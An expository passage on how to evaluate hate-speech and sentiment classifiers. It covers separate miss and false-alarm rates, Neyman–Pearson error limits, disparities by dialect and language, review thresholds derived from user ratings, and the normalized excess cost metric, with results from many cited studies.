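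On the benchmark's original "hateful" label, LLaVA-1.6, a small open model trained for the task, was 73% accurate, and GPT-5.1, used without further training, was 80% accurate. LLaVA missed 75% of the hateful memes and flagged 1% of the others, while GPT-5.1 missed 17% and flagged 22%. Out of 1,000 memes, 350 of them hateful, LLaVA would miss about 260 and wrongly flag about 7, while GPT-5.1 would miss about 60 and wrongly flag about 140. A platform that switched from LLaVA to GPT-5.1 for the seven-point gain in accuracy would also be adopting a very different policy on speech.

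Finer labels also changed the balance between misses and false alarms. When Herrmann and colleagues trained and tested a second open model, Qwen2.5-VL, on intolerance instead of hatefulness, its miss rate fell from 58% to 36% and its false-alarm rate rose from 4% to 9%. They summarise each model by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the miss rate, and treat a result near zero as balanced. Reported alone, that figure would let the two kinds of error cancel out, so a model with a 50% miss rate and a 50% false-alarm rate would score zero.

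Commercial services with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services in 2024. On a dataset of mostly implicit hate, Google's Natural Language service was 63% accurate and Jigsaw's Perspective was 62% accurate. Google's service flagged 39% of the harmless items and missed 36% of the hateful ones, while Perspective flagged 1% of the harmless items and missed 75% of the hateful ones.

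### Limits in place of prices

A platform that knows a classifier's two error rates still needs a rule for deciding what to do. The rule that fits separate reporting sets an *error limit*, a maximum rate for one kind of error that no gain elsewhere can offset, and then optimises something else. Statisticians call the simplest version Neyman–Pearson classification. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) sets out a form in which the developer considers only classifiers whose miss rate is at or below a chosen limit, and picks the one with the fewest false alarms. The developer doesn't need to know the prevalence or assign a cost to either error.

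*Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (Tian and Feng, 2021) extends the rule to more than two classes, as sentiment work requires. A hotel chain could limit its classifier to mislabelling at most 10% of unfavourable reviews, so that complaints reach the staff, and then minimise errors on the other reviews. It could also limit one specific kind of error, such as labelling complaints as praise.

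In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) use a system with two thresholds, and a reviewer handles every post that scores between them. They chose the thresholds that sent the fewest posts to review while letting through at most 5% of hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of non-hateful ones. The first limit is stricter because they consider it more serious to let hate through than to flag a non-hateful post.

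One study tested how a detector handles posts that mix languages, as multilingual users often do online. The researchers started with a labelled English dataset covering 34 identity groups and generated two versions of each post, one in *code-mixed* Tamil–English and one in Tamil alone. They checked 500 pairs by hand and discarded about a quarter of the candidates. The detector was an older multilingual model that they had trained on English posts. They tuned its thresholds on 738 English posts, then kept those thresholds fixed while testing 3,017 posts in all three forms.

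| Version of the post | Hateful posts allowed | Non-hateful posts flagged | Posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Code-mixed | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |

The system's action changed for about 27% of posts between the English and code-mixed versions, and for 56% between English and Tamil. It sent the English post "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim" to a reviewer but flagged the code-mixed version. From English to code-mixed posts, false flags rose by half, while hateful posts got through about a quarter as often. Averaging the two error rates would hide nearly all of this difference, because the average is 5.5% for English and 5.8% for code-mixed posts.

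The code-mixed false-flag rate is over the 10% limit, but by less than the sampling error for a test of this size. The evidence for a rise from 6.9% is much stronger. The code-mixed posts also came from one automatic generator, so the rate on real code-mixed posts might be higher or lower.

The review column matters as much as the limits. Results for Tamil posts met both limits, but nearly two-thirds of the posts had to wait for a person. HateBERT, another detector in the study, met both limits perfectly by sending every post to review. A platform therefore needs to limit the review rate as well as automatic errors. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried sending a post to review whenever its English and code-mixed versions received different actions. This cut false flags on code-mixed posts to 4.6% and raised the review rate to 36%, but a real platform would first have to produce an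 English version of every post.

Even on familiar text, the miss rate in testing needs to be below the limit by some margin. If a developer tunes the threshold until the classifier misses exactly 5% of the hateful test comments, the true miss rate will be above 5% about half the time. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for rare classes, covers an algorithm that chooses a stricter threshold, so that the true rate has only a small probability of exceeding the limit. With 400 hateful test comments, a developer who wants to be 95% sure of staying within 5% should accept no more than 12 misses, or 3%. The margin leads to more false alarms. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* points out that without a margin, no method that converges on the best permitted classifier can guarantee the limit on a finite sample.

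### Errors by dialect, language and target

A platform can keep its average error rate within a limit while one group suffers far more errors than another. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion classifiers, which are similar to sentiment classifiers, on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. Half were rich in features of African American Vernacular English, and three African American speakers of the dialect labelled those. The popular model SpanEmo detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in General American English and 60% of those in the African American dialect. If a company had equal numbers of each, its overall false-alarm rate would be just over 42%, which is far from the rate for either group. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because so few people labelled the dialect tweets, which all date from 2010 to 2014. But a gap that wide matters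 to any firm using such a model to measure how its customers feel.

In comparisons across languages, one error rate can mislead without the other. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful statements without slurs or profanity, and on harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a reply quoting an insult to condemn it. The table gives their results for two of the systems, both built to screen requests to chatbots.

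| | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both systems flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi but also missed the most hate in that language. A simple keyword list in the same test missed all the Hindi hate and flagged no harmless Hindi sentences, because its Hindi entries were in a different script from the test sentences. If a platform published only its wrongful removals, Hindi speakers would appear to be its best-treated users.

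PolyGuard flagged harmless sentences most often in Arabic, and it missed hate more often in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi. The finding about missed hate is stronger, because the differences in false alarms between languages are no larger than chance would produce. The test sentences are deliberately confusing, so none of these rates would carry over to ordinary comments. Two of the three authors co-founded a company that develops moderation systems and the third advises it, though they tested none of its products.

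When an evaluator splits results many ways, chance alone can produce large differences between groups. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with the same true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases per language, the best and worst measured rates differed by 9 percentage points on average. They calculate that, for each kind of error, detecting one language with a rate 10 points worse takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful, finding 200 hateful ones by random sampling means labelling nearly 29,000 tweets in every language. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of cases and a confidence interval beside each rate. Even a reliable figure for a language can hide differences between countries that share it, as Tonneau and colleagues note in *HateDay*.

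Error rates can depend on the group a comment is about as well as on who wrote it. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 of the 400 were toxic. Flagging so many harmless statements makes it hard for people to discuss their own lives. Most services also often failed to detect hate against disabled people, which leaves them exposed to it.

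Results can also differ by rule. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 92% accurate on one dataset at judging whether an author had harmful intent, but it caught only 25% of the comments written with such intent. When the rule concerned offensive wording, it caught 91% of the comments that broke the rule but was only 57% accurate, mainly because of false alarms.

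### The price inside a limit

Defenders of expected cost reply that a limit on errors implies costs for them, whether or not anyone states those costs. Tian and Feng use this connection to find the best classifier within the limits, by searching for the costs that would lead to the same choice. Suppose a platform choosing between A and B allows at most 10% misses. Only B qualifies, so the platform acts as if λ were at least 9.8, the break-even point between the two.

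The break-even point depends on prevalence, so the same 10% limit implies a λ of at least 1.8 on a forum where 10% of comments are harmful and at least 28 on one where 0.7% are. It's hard to see why a missed threat should matter sixteen times as much on the second forum.

Once a classifier meets the limits, further improvement also doesn't count in its favor. Suppose one classifier misses 9.9% of harmful comments and flags 1.00% of acceptable ones, and another misses 2% and flags 1.01%. On 100,000 comments with 2% prevalence, the second would catch 158 more harmful comments and raise about ten more false alarms. The first would still be selected, because the second exceeds the 1% limit on false alarms.

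A limit can also sound stricter than it is. On the same 100,000 comments, a classifier with a 2% false-alarm rate and a 15% miss rate would correctly remove 1,700 comments and wrongly remove 1,960, so more than half of its removals would be mistakes. A platform that wants its removals to be reliable should directly limit the share of them that are mistaken, as Meta's error budget does.

### When no classifier passes

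A platform can always meet a single limit by flagging everything or nothing. With two limits there may be no solution, and Tian and Feng designed their algorithms to detect such cases. Limits of 15% on misses and 2% on false alarms rule out both A, which misses 20%, and B, which has a false alarm rate of 3%. Switching the classifier off would also break the limit on misses, since the platform would then miss everything. Assigning each comment to A or B by coin toss would meet both limits exactly, because 15% and 2% are the midpoints of the two classifiers' rates. But it would leave no margin and be difficult to justify to an author whose comment happened to go to B.

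Expected cost always picks an option, but finding that no option meets the limits can prompt the platform to look for a better one. If A and B are two thresholds on one classifier, the platform could remove comments that score above A's threshold and send reviewers the 2,160 that fall between the two. If the reviewers are accurate, the platform would wrongly remove 1% of acceptable comments and miss 10% of harmful ones.

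Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a real platform in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages from one day in 2022, and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. Newer models may do better, but people agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful, which limits how low any measured error rate can go.

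The models were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so a moderator reading only those would find roughly one hateful tweet in 22. For English, the researchers estimated that hiring enough moderators to prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. If no automatic system can meet both limits, that may therefore be a reason to hire people rather than loosen the limits.

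### Arguing for limits without a common unit

Separate limits on two kinds of error imply a rate of exchange between them, but people can set the limits without knowing that rate. Suppose a city limits both lead in tap water and noise at night. An economist could work out the implied rate from the cost of tightening each limit, but the council didn't need it to set either one, and quoting it wouldn't persuade residents whom the noise keeps awake.

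A platform can likewise defend its false-alarm limit to commenters by explaining what a wrongful removal does to them and how quickly they can get it reversed, and its miss limit to the targets of abuse by explaining how much will get through and what happens when they report it. Each group can object to its own limit without first agreeing how many wrongful removals are as bad as one missed threat. An auditor can check the false-alarm limit using only a sample of acceptable comments, and two auditors who disagree about λ should still reach the same answer, which they couldn't do with a limit on expected cost.

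This reply doesn't explain why the implied λ should vary sixteenfold between forums. A team that sets limits should still calculate the λ they imply at its own platform's prevalence, and reconsider the limits if nobody will defend that value. A team that prefers expected cost should also publish both error rates, because readers can use them and the prevalence to calculate the cost at any λ, but can't recover the two rates from the total.

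## Letting users' judgements set the weights

Developers often choose the cost ratio or the error limit by intuition. A third approach is to measure how bad people find each error. For example, a platform can ask the people who will be affected by both errors how many wrongful removals are as bad as one missed threat, and use their answers as the weights.

There is a strong case for letting users' judgements set the weights. A developer's guess is also a judgement about how bad errors are, but it comes from one person who may never have lost a post or received a threat. A survey draws on more people, and others can repeat or criticise it. It is also cheap enough to run before anyone builds the classifier, and it can reveal things the developer overlooked, such as how much depends on what happens after the classifier flags something.

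### Acceptability of accuracy

Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, designed a survey to find out whether a classifier with, say, an F1 score of 0.85 is good enough for its users. They measure *acceptability of accuracy*, which is how willing people are to accept a system's errors in a particular application. (Perceived accuracy is different: it is how accurate the system seems to them.)

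The survey first described an application, such as a monitor that tracks how much electricity each appliance uses. Participants then read 16 scenarios, one for each combination of four levels of precision and four of recall, from 50% to 100%. The scenarios used counts because people tend to reason better with them than with percentages. In one, the participant had used a clothes dryer ten times in three months. The monitor recognised eight of those uses, mistook two for another appliance, and twice reported the dryer when something else was running. For each scenario, participants rated on seven-point scales how likely they were to find the accuracy acceptable, to find the system useful, and to start using it.

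Of the 50 participants, 26 rated the electricity monitor, a tool for locating colleagues at work, and a home alarm that texts the owner when a stranger comes in. The other 24 rated the same alarm and a version that calls the police. Fourteen people did not finish the survey, but each completed the questions for at least one application.

Kay and colleagues then looked for the average of precision and recall that best predicted whether people would find the accuracy acceptable. The best fit was a weighted geometric mean,

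precisionᵅ × recall¹⁻ᵅ,

where α runs from 0, if people value only recall, to 1, if they value only precision. In the second group, α was 0.42 for the alarm that texts the owner and 0.53 for the one that calls the police. People put up with more false alarms when each one cost them only a glance at the phone. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the action alone changed their tolerance.

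A shift of that size can change which classifier a team should choose. In the earlier example, the cautious moderation system had 50% precision and 60% recall, and the eager one had 38% precision and 80% recall. Suppose, for illustration, that people weigh errors as they did for the texting alarm when a platform hides a comment behind a warning, and as they did for the police alarm when it suspends the author. The eager system then scores higher for hiding comments, at 0.586 to 0.556, while the cautious one scores slightly higher for suspensions, at 0.545 to 0.540.

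An α above 0.5 does not mean that people mind a false alarm more than a miss. If the number of real break-ins is fixed, the formula implies a cost ratio of

λ = 1/(α × precision) − 1.

At 50% precision, one missed intruder counts as much as 3.8 false alarms for the texting alarm and 2.8 for the police alarm. At 90% precision, the ratios fall to 1.6 and 1.1. One more false alarm matters less when there are already many, so a team cannot convert α into a single λ and use it everywhere.

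The direction of the effect is better established than the exact numbers. The 95% interval for the difference between the two alarms ran from 0.01 to 0.22. The other group's α for the texting alarm was 0.30, which is 0.12 below 0.42 and about the same as the difference between 0.42 and 0.53. Chance could explain that gap in groups this small, or people may judge a text message differently when the alternative is a police car.

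Kay and colleagues suggest that a team with a mediocre classifier should consider changing how it uses the output before spending years improving accuracy. A platform could move doubtful comments down the page instead of deleting them. A hotel chain could use a rough sentiment classifier to track guests' mood from month to month, but should hesitate to use the classifier to set staff bonuses.

### Imagined errors and real ones

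People may not know how they would feel about errors they have only read about. Kay and colleagues tested this with rain forecasts, whose errors people experience regularly without knowing the error rate. Twenty-two people rated the weather apps and websites they already used, for the past 30 days and the past year. Then they rated imaginary versions of one of those services, each with a stated number of errors. The researchers had a year of real forecasts for Seattle, so they could compare the two sets of ratings at known levels of accuracy.

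The researchers predicted each participant's rating of the real service from that person's answers about imaginary ones, after adjusting for how the other participants' real and imaginary ratings differed. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale, only 0.16 points better than guessing the median rating every time, which would have been off by 1.09. The improvement was small partly because most people rated their real forecasts as acceptable, which left little variation to predict.

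Participants also rated real forecasts more favourably than imaginary ones of the same accuracy, and accuracy affected their ratings of real forecasts less. This may be partly a selection effect, because people rated only the services they still used, and anyone who found a forecast unacceptable had probably switched. The problem is worse for a platform that surveys its current users, because the survey misses people who left after months of abuse or a wrongful ban. Users who stayed may also rate errors as acceptable because they are resigned to them.

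The relative weights were more reliable. The estimate of α was 0.46, a slight preference for recall, and 88% of participants said that unexpected rain was worse than a forecast of rain that never came. Surveys like this are therefore more useful for weighing one error against another than for predicting whether people will accept a system. Similarly, Kay and colleagues would, without data from actual use, trust the survey to choose what a classifier should optimise but not to predict its acceptability.

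### Rating moderation errors

Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, surveyed 160 social media users from an online panel about hate speech detection, 24 in a pilot and 136 in the main survey. Participants said whether they agreed, and how strongly, with the decisions of an invented platform, SocialNet, on 40 real tweets, half of them hateful. There were eight tweets for each of five outcomes: the two kinds of correct decision, a false alarm, a miss, and abstention, in which the post would stay visible until a moderator checked it within 24 hours.

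Half of the main group answered by *magnitude estimation*, a method psychologists developed to study how people perceive things like loudness. The scale has no upper limit. A participant who gives one decision 50 writes 100 for a decision she finds twice as bad, and 300 for one three times as bad as that. The other half used a scale that stopped at 100, so she could not have given the last answer on it. Lammerts and colleagues preferred the open scale because a review threshold depends on how many times worse one outcome is than another, and an ordinary agree–disagree scale shows only which is worse.

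Some people give ratings in the tens and others in the thousands, so the researchers divided each person's ratings by that person's largest one and multiplied by 100. They then took the median rating for each tweet and averaged the medians of the eight tweets for each outcome. The score for agreement between raters is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

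| Outcome | Value, magnitude estimation | Agreement | Value, 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful post flagged | 18.15 | 0.07 | 77.00 |
| Innocent post left alone | 36.32 | 0.10 | 86.31 |
| Innocent post flagged (false alarm) | −16.69 | 0.39 | −51.00 |
| Hateful post left alone (miss) | −28.08 | 0.92 | −62.43 |
| Post sent to a moderator | −4.82 | −0.31 | −16.37 |

Lammerts and colleagues found that participants rated missed hate speech as worse than a false alarm, by a factor of 1.7 on the open scale and 1.2 on the other. This contradicts their own statement that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished.

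The result changes again when correct decisions are counted too. Elkan's general rule uses the gap between the wrong decision and the right one, which is 18.15 + 28.08 = 46.23 for a hateful post and 36.32 + 16.69 = 53.01 for an innocent one. That makes λ about 0.87, so a false alarm now counts as slightly worse than a miss, because participants approved so strongly of leaving innocent posts alone. If SocialNet could only flag a post or leave it, it should flag anything with a probability of hate above 0.37 when only errors count, and above 0.53 when correct decisions count as well.

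Agreement was high for misses and close to zero for correct decisions. For abstention, people agreed less than chance would predict. Agreement across all outcomes together was 0.78, but much of that presumably reflects most people giving correct decisions positive scores and errors negative ones. It is weaker evidence that they agreed on the ratios, which the threshold depends on.

### From ratings to a review threshold

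The ratings can go straight into the earlier abstention formula. For the label "hateful", the machine should decide on its own when its confidence is above

(−4.82 + 16.69) / (18.15 + 16.69) = 0.34,

and for "not hateful" when it is above 0.36. With two labels, a classifier's confidence in the one it picks is never below 0.5, so on these values it should never ask for help.

Lammerts and colleagues found much the same when they tried the ratings on real models, but they thought penalising errors mattered more than rewarding correct decisions. They repeated the analysis with the value of every correct decision set to zero, reasoning that users may expect a platform to get things right. The thresholds then rise to 0.71 for "hateful" and 0.83 for "not hateful", so the platform flags a post when the probability of hate is above 0.71, leaves it alone below 0.17, and sends everything in between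 to a moderator. The 100-point scale gives similar thresholds, 0.68 and 0.74.

The participants supplied the ratings, but the researchers' choice of zero point determined whether moderators would see any posts. Participants gave correct decisions large positive values even though they had read that SocialNet was expected to classify posts correctly. A team that discards those values needs its own reason, and should publish the thresholds with and without them.

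The models in the experiment were a logistic regression, a convolutional neural network and DistilBERT, a small language model, all well behind what a platform could use today. When the tweets came from the same source as the training data and the value of correct decisions was set to zero, the models passed 20% to 32% of them to people. Accuracy on the rest rose from about 85% to about 93%. On tweets from a different source, the models were right less than two-thirds of the time, and the best policy was to pass on at least 98% of them. The best confidence thresholds for those tweets were 0.96 or higher, well above what the user ratings alone imply, because the models were often confident and wrong, and user ratings can't make up for such poor calibration.

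The preferred model also changed. The convolutional network was the least accurate of the three models on both sets of tweets, but it had the highest value on both when correct decisions were valued at zero. This is weak evidence for choosing it, because the researchers' formula adds value for each wrong label a model hands over to a person and subtracts value for each correct one. A model that mislabelled every post and handed them all over would score higher than one that labelled every post correctly without help. Giving every handed-over post the same value, as Sayin and colleagues did, makes more sense. DistilBERT would then score higher than the network on the familiar tweets, if misses made up a similar share of both models' errors.

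The ratings also apply only to the action participants had in mind. In the pilot, SocialNet removed the posts it flagged, and participants agreed poorly with one another. For the main survey, the researchers changed the penalty to a lower place in the feed and explained the consequences in more detail. The −16.69 for a false alarm is therefore a rating of wrongly lowering a post in the feed. The home alarm results suggest that people would rate a wrongful deletion or suspension as worse, so a platform that deletes posts should not use these numbers.

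### Whose ratings count

Participants in the SocialNet survey answered as bystanders, imagining that they were scrolling through a feed in which a post had appeared or failed to appear. Wrongly flagging a post harms its author more than it harms a bystander, and missing abuse harms the target more. One of the missed posts was a tweet about wanting to rape a woman, and people who have received messages like that may rate it very differently from people who haven't.

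Even if the sample includes targets of abuse, the arithmetic can hide their answers. Dividing each person's ratings by their largest rating makes everyone's strongest reaction equal to 100, whether they have had death threats or have only been annoyed. This relies on the common scale that Hutchinson and colleagues questioned. Taking the median then removes more of the difference between targets and other raters. Suppose that 20 of 68 raters have been targets of abuse and rate a miss at −100, while the other 48 rate it at −20. The median is −20, the same as if none of the 20 had been targets. The mean would be about −44, which matches neither group's rating.

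Lammerts and colleagues compared groups of users and found that ratings of false alarms varied with nationality, language and ethnicity, while ratings of misses did not. But only four of their 30 comparisons were significant, when chance alone would produce one or two, and a sample of 68 is too small to settle whether the groups differ.

Much larger samples show that groups differ in what they want removed. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed about 500,000 judgements by 16,221 Americans on comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Women chose removal for the same comments slightly more often than men (33% against 30%), and Asian respondents did so most often (39%). Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators, in which one randomly chosen member decided each comment, and measured how much of the toxicity perceived by each group the teams would remove.

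When the team matched the US population, moderation removed 17.5% of the toxicity that women perceived and 14.9% of what men perceived. With a team resembling Reddit's mostly male moderators, the figures were 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. With every realistic team, including the representative one, lesbian, gay and bisexual users were less protected than other users, and Black users were less protected than other racial groups. Lesbian, gay and bisexual people had to make up about 40% of the team before users like them were as well protected as everyone else. When five moderators voted on each comment, the share needed rose to about 70%, because a majority vote lets the larger group override the smaller one more reliably than a random draw does.

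These results bear only indirectly on how to weight errors. Respondents said which comments should be removed, but not how many wrongful removals they would accept to get rid of them. The measure of protection also doesn't count false alarms, so a team that deleted everything would score 100%. The simulation does show that a representative sample can still produce rules that serve some groups badly.

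Users' judgements also differ with their politics. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) found that Democrats wanted a false headline removed with a probability of 0.69, and Republicans with a probability of 0.34. An equal mixture of the two would give about 0.5, which matches neither party's view. *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in ten countries, in which support for moderating a hateful post varied with country and ideology, but little with the group that the post attacked. YouGov's *Three key findings from the 2025 Digital News Report* describes a similar split over legal but possibly harmful content, with Britons and Germans the most likely to say that platforms remove too little. A single worldwide λ set from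 such answers would therefore depend on which countries the platform chose to survey.

People do agree on some things. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) had 2,622 people in Germany and the United States judge posts much as a moderator would, and participants supported harsher penalties for posts they found more hateful. This is a reason to ask users to rate missed threats, slurs and insults separately instead of giving one rating for all misses.

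### Asking the people who bear the errors

The obvious remedy is to sample the people most exposed to each error and report their ratings separately. The people targeted by abuse are often the same people whose posts are wrongly removed. Hartmann and colleagues note that moderation tools can both miss abuse of a marginalised group and block that group's own speech. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed, cites research showing that platforms moderate transgender users, African American users and political conservatives more often than others. Ratings from people who face both errors deserve particular attention, because their position is much like that of someone setting her own spam filter.

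People within a sampled group also disagree. For *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), researchers asked disabled social media users how they wanted to deal with hate aimed at disabled people. A couple wanted to switch all of it off. A few wanted to see some of it for their own safety, because they may need to know about a death threat, for example. Most preferred a warning before the post but disagreed about how much it should reveal. An average for "disabled users" would hide these differences, just as a national average does.

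The choice of raters doesn't always affect the decision. Two groups whose ratings imply different values of λ can still agree on classifier A, as long as both values are below 9.8, its break-even point with B. If only one group's λ is above that point, the platform has to choose between the groups, and reporting the two values separately makes that choice visible. For such cases, Chen and Lee suggest *jury learning*, in which the developer states which groups a classifier should learn from and in what proportions. The proportions are still a political choice, but other people can see and dispute them.

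Asking people to compare classifiers can also make their answers more reliable. Few people can put a number on how bad a missed insult is, but many can say which of two sets of results they prefer. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced a method based on such choices. If someone compares the errors of A and B and prefers B, her λ must be above 9.8. If the next pair breaks even at 20 and she picks the classifier with fewer false alarms, her λ is between 9.8 and 20. Each answer narrows the range, so a few well-chosen pairs give a usable figure.

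*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) reports a trial with ten people. After estimating each person's weights, the researchers showed that person 15 new pairs and checked whether the weights predicted the choices. For nine of the ten people, the weights predicted at least 13 of the 15 choices (more than 85%), so people's trade-offs were fairly stable within one sitting. The trial didn't test whether the same people would choose the same way after living with the errors for a month, so a platform should repeat its survey after launch and try to reach people who have left.

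Platforms can avoid some of the averaging by letting people choose. *Personal moderation* tools, such as word filters and sensitivity sliders, affect only what one user sees. Someone who finds a missed insult nine times as bad as a wrongly hidden comment could hide everything with a score above 0.1, and someone who minds both equally could set the slider at 0.5. A common threshold based on their average λ of 5 would be 0.17, which suits neither. *Take the Power Back* (2026) applies this idea to Instagram by asking activists targeted by hate speech which controls they wanted and on which screens. Users often know context that an automated system lacks, such as whether a word is an insult or a joke between friends.

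A slider works well for errors that affect only the person who sets it. It does not help an author whose post the platform has already deleted, and it cannot stop a threat or a false rumour from reaching everyone else. Similarly, some of the disabled users saw little use in a tool that would reword hateful comments for them if everybody else could still read the originals.

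## Weighting each error by how clear-cut the case was

A fourth approach penalizes a miss more heavily when more people agree that the comment is toxic. Surveys of how bad people find each error usually produce one weight for all misses and another for all false alarms, but some misses are much harder to excuse than others. If ten out of ten people call a comment toxic and the classifier leaves it up, it has made an error that none of them would have made. If only six call it toxic, the other four would have left it up too.

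The label on a divided comment depends on who was on the panel. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic, a random panel of ten would still fail to produce a toxic majority about 37% of the time, so an evaluator who counts every mismatch as a full error is partly measuring luck. Replacing the classifier with a moderator wouldn't help much, because moderators would also split over the comment, whereas almost any moderator would correctly label a comment on which the annotators were unanimous.

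The people affected also have a stronger complaint when the error is clear. A user whose soup recipe is removed as hate speech could not have seen it coming, and nobody at the platform could give her a reason. The target of a threat that every annotator recognised has a similar complaint when the platform leaves the threat up. A user whose borderline joke is removed may be annoyed but can see how it happened.

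### Normalized excess cost

Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, turn this view into a metric called *normalized excess cost*, or NEC. Each comment first gets a cost from its annotators' votes on whether it is toxic:

cost = | log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)) |.

The logarithm is the natural one. Its absolute value gives the cost, and its sign gives the label, toxic or acceptable. Adding 1 to each count keeps the cost finite when the vote is unanimous. A 10–0 vote gives log 11, or about 2.40, and a 6–4 vote gives log(7/5), or about 0.34, so one error on a 10–0 comment outweighs seven errors on 6–4 comments. For a 5–5 vote, the cost is zero whichever label the classifier chooses.

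The evaluator then adds up the costs of the comments the classifier got wrong and divides by the total cost of all comments in the test. The result, NEC, runs from 0% to 100%, and random guessing scores 50% on average. If every comment had the same cost, NEC would equal the ordinary error rate.

In a test of ten comments, five with unanimous votes and five that split 6–4, the total cost is 5 × 2.40 + 5 × 0.34 = 13.7. A classifier that gets one unanimous comment wrong has an error rate of 10% and an NEC of 17.5%. A classifier that gets all five divided comments wrong has an error rate of 50% but an NEC of only about 12%. Anyone who adopts NEC has to be comfortable preferring the second classifier.

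"Excess cost" is what decision theorists call regret, the loss from taking the worse action instead of the better one. Kang and Mussmann assume that this loss is small when people are almost evenly divided. Most objections to NEC are to that assumption.

### Results on toxic comments and other data

Kang and Mussmann tested the metric on four real datasets. They used votes to weight errors in two of them, Jigsaw's 1.8 million online comments, which crowd workers labelled for toxicity, and a set of photographs of turkeys that may have visible injuries. The third dataset contains survey records for predicting high blood pressure. Its errors are weighted by the reading's distance from a cut-off of 130, so mistaking a reading of 180 for normal counts fifty times as much as mistaking a reading of 131. The fourth contains photographs of wild and cultivated plants, with weights based on a language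 model's ratings of how obviously wild or cultivated each plant was.

| Data | Model | Error rate | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | Simple word-based model | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Jigsaw comments | RoBERTa, used without retraining | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Jigsaw comments | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Turkey injuries | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| Wild or cultivated plants | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 11.1% | 9.3% |
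| High blood pressure | Boosted decision trees | 21.7% | 14.8% |

Dividing NEC by the error rate gives the average weight of an error relative to that of an item. For the word-based model on Jigsaw, this ratio is about a third, so its mistakes were mostly on comments the annotators disagreed about. For the plants, it is more than four-fifths, so the model was wrong about obvious plants nearly as often as about doubtful ones.

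The choice of metric can change which model a team picks. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, made about 60 fewer errors per 10,000 comments than the word-based model. Its NEC was no lower, so the comments it still misclassified were, on average, more clear-cut. A team choosing by NEC would therefore have no reason to pay for the larger model, despite its lower error rate.

NEC, like accuracy, needs to be compared with the score of a system that flags nothing. For the Jigsaw comments, that score can be estimated from a training experiment in which a model gave practically every comment the same label and had an NEC of 97.3%. The label must have been "toxic", because most of the comments are acceptable and labelling them all acceptable could not produce such a high NEC. Flagging nothing would therefore give an NEC of about 2.7%. The word-based model and the fine-tuned RoBERTa,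 at about 1.8%, each avoid only about a third of that cost. The RoBERTa that the researchers did not retrain, at 3.3%, is worse than having no classifier.

NEC also depends on how the evaluator turns votes into costs. Kang and Mussmann tried the vote margin, which is the difference between the yes and no votes as a share of all votes, and a cost based on entropy, which measures how uncertain the vote is. One error on a 10–0 comment counts as much as five errors on 6–4 comments with the margin, and as much as about 29 with entropy. The word-based model's NEC was 1.6% with the margin and 0.9% with entropy. The choice hardly changed the order of the models and training methods on the two datasets with votes, so NEC is more useful for comparing classifiers on the same test than for measuring how much harm a classifier does.

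The weight also depends on the size of the panel. The standard formula gives an error a weight of 1.39 when three people voted unanimously and 6.91 when a thousand did, though the thousand may have found the comment no clearer than the three did. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) describes a dataset in which every comment had at least three annotators and some had thousands. An evaluator with data like that should use the vote margin or draw the same number of votes for each comment.

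A language model's confidence appears to be a poor substitute for annotators' votes in setting the cost of each error. On 500 Jigsaw comments, Kang and Mussmann found that a language model chose the same label as the annotators 73% of the time, but its confidence had almost no relationship to how strongly the annotators agreed (rank correlation 0.09). They recommend using votes where they exist.

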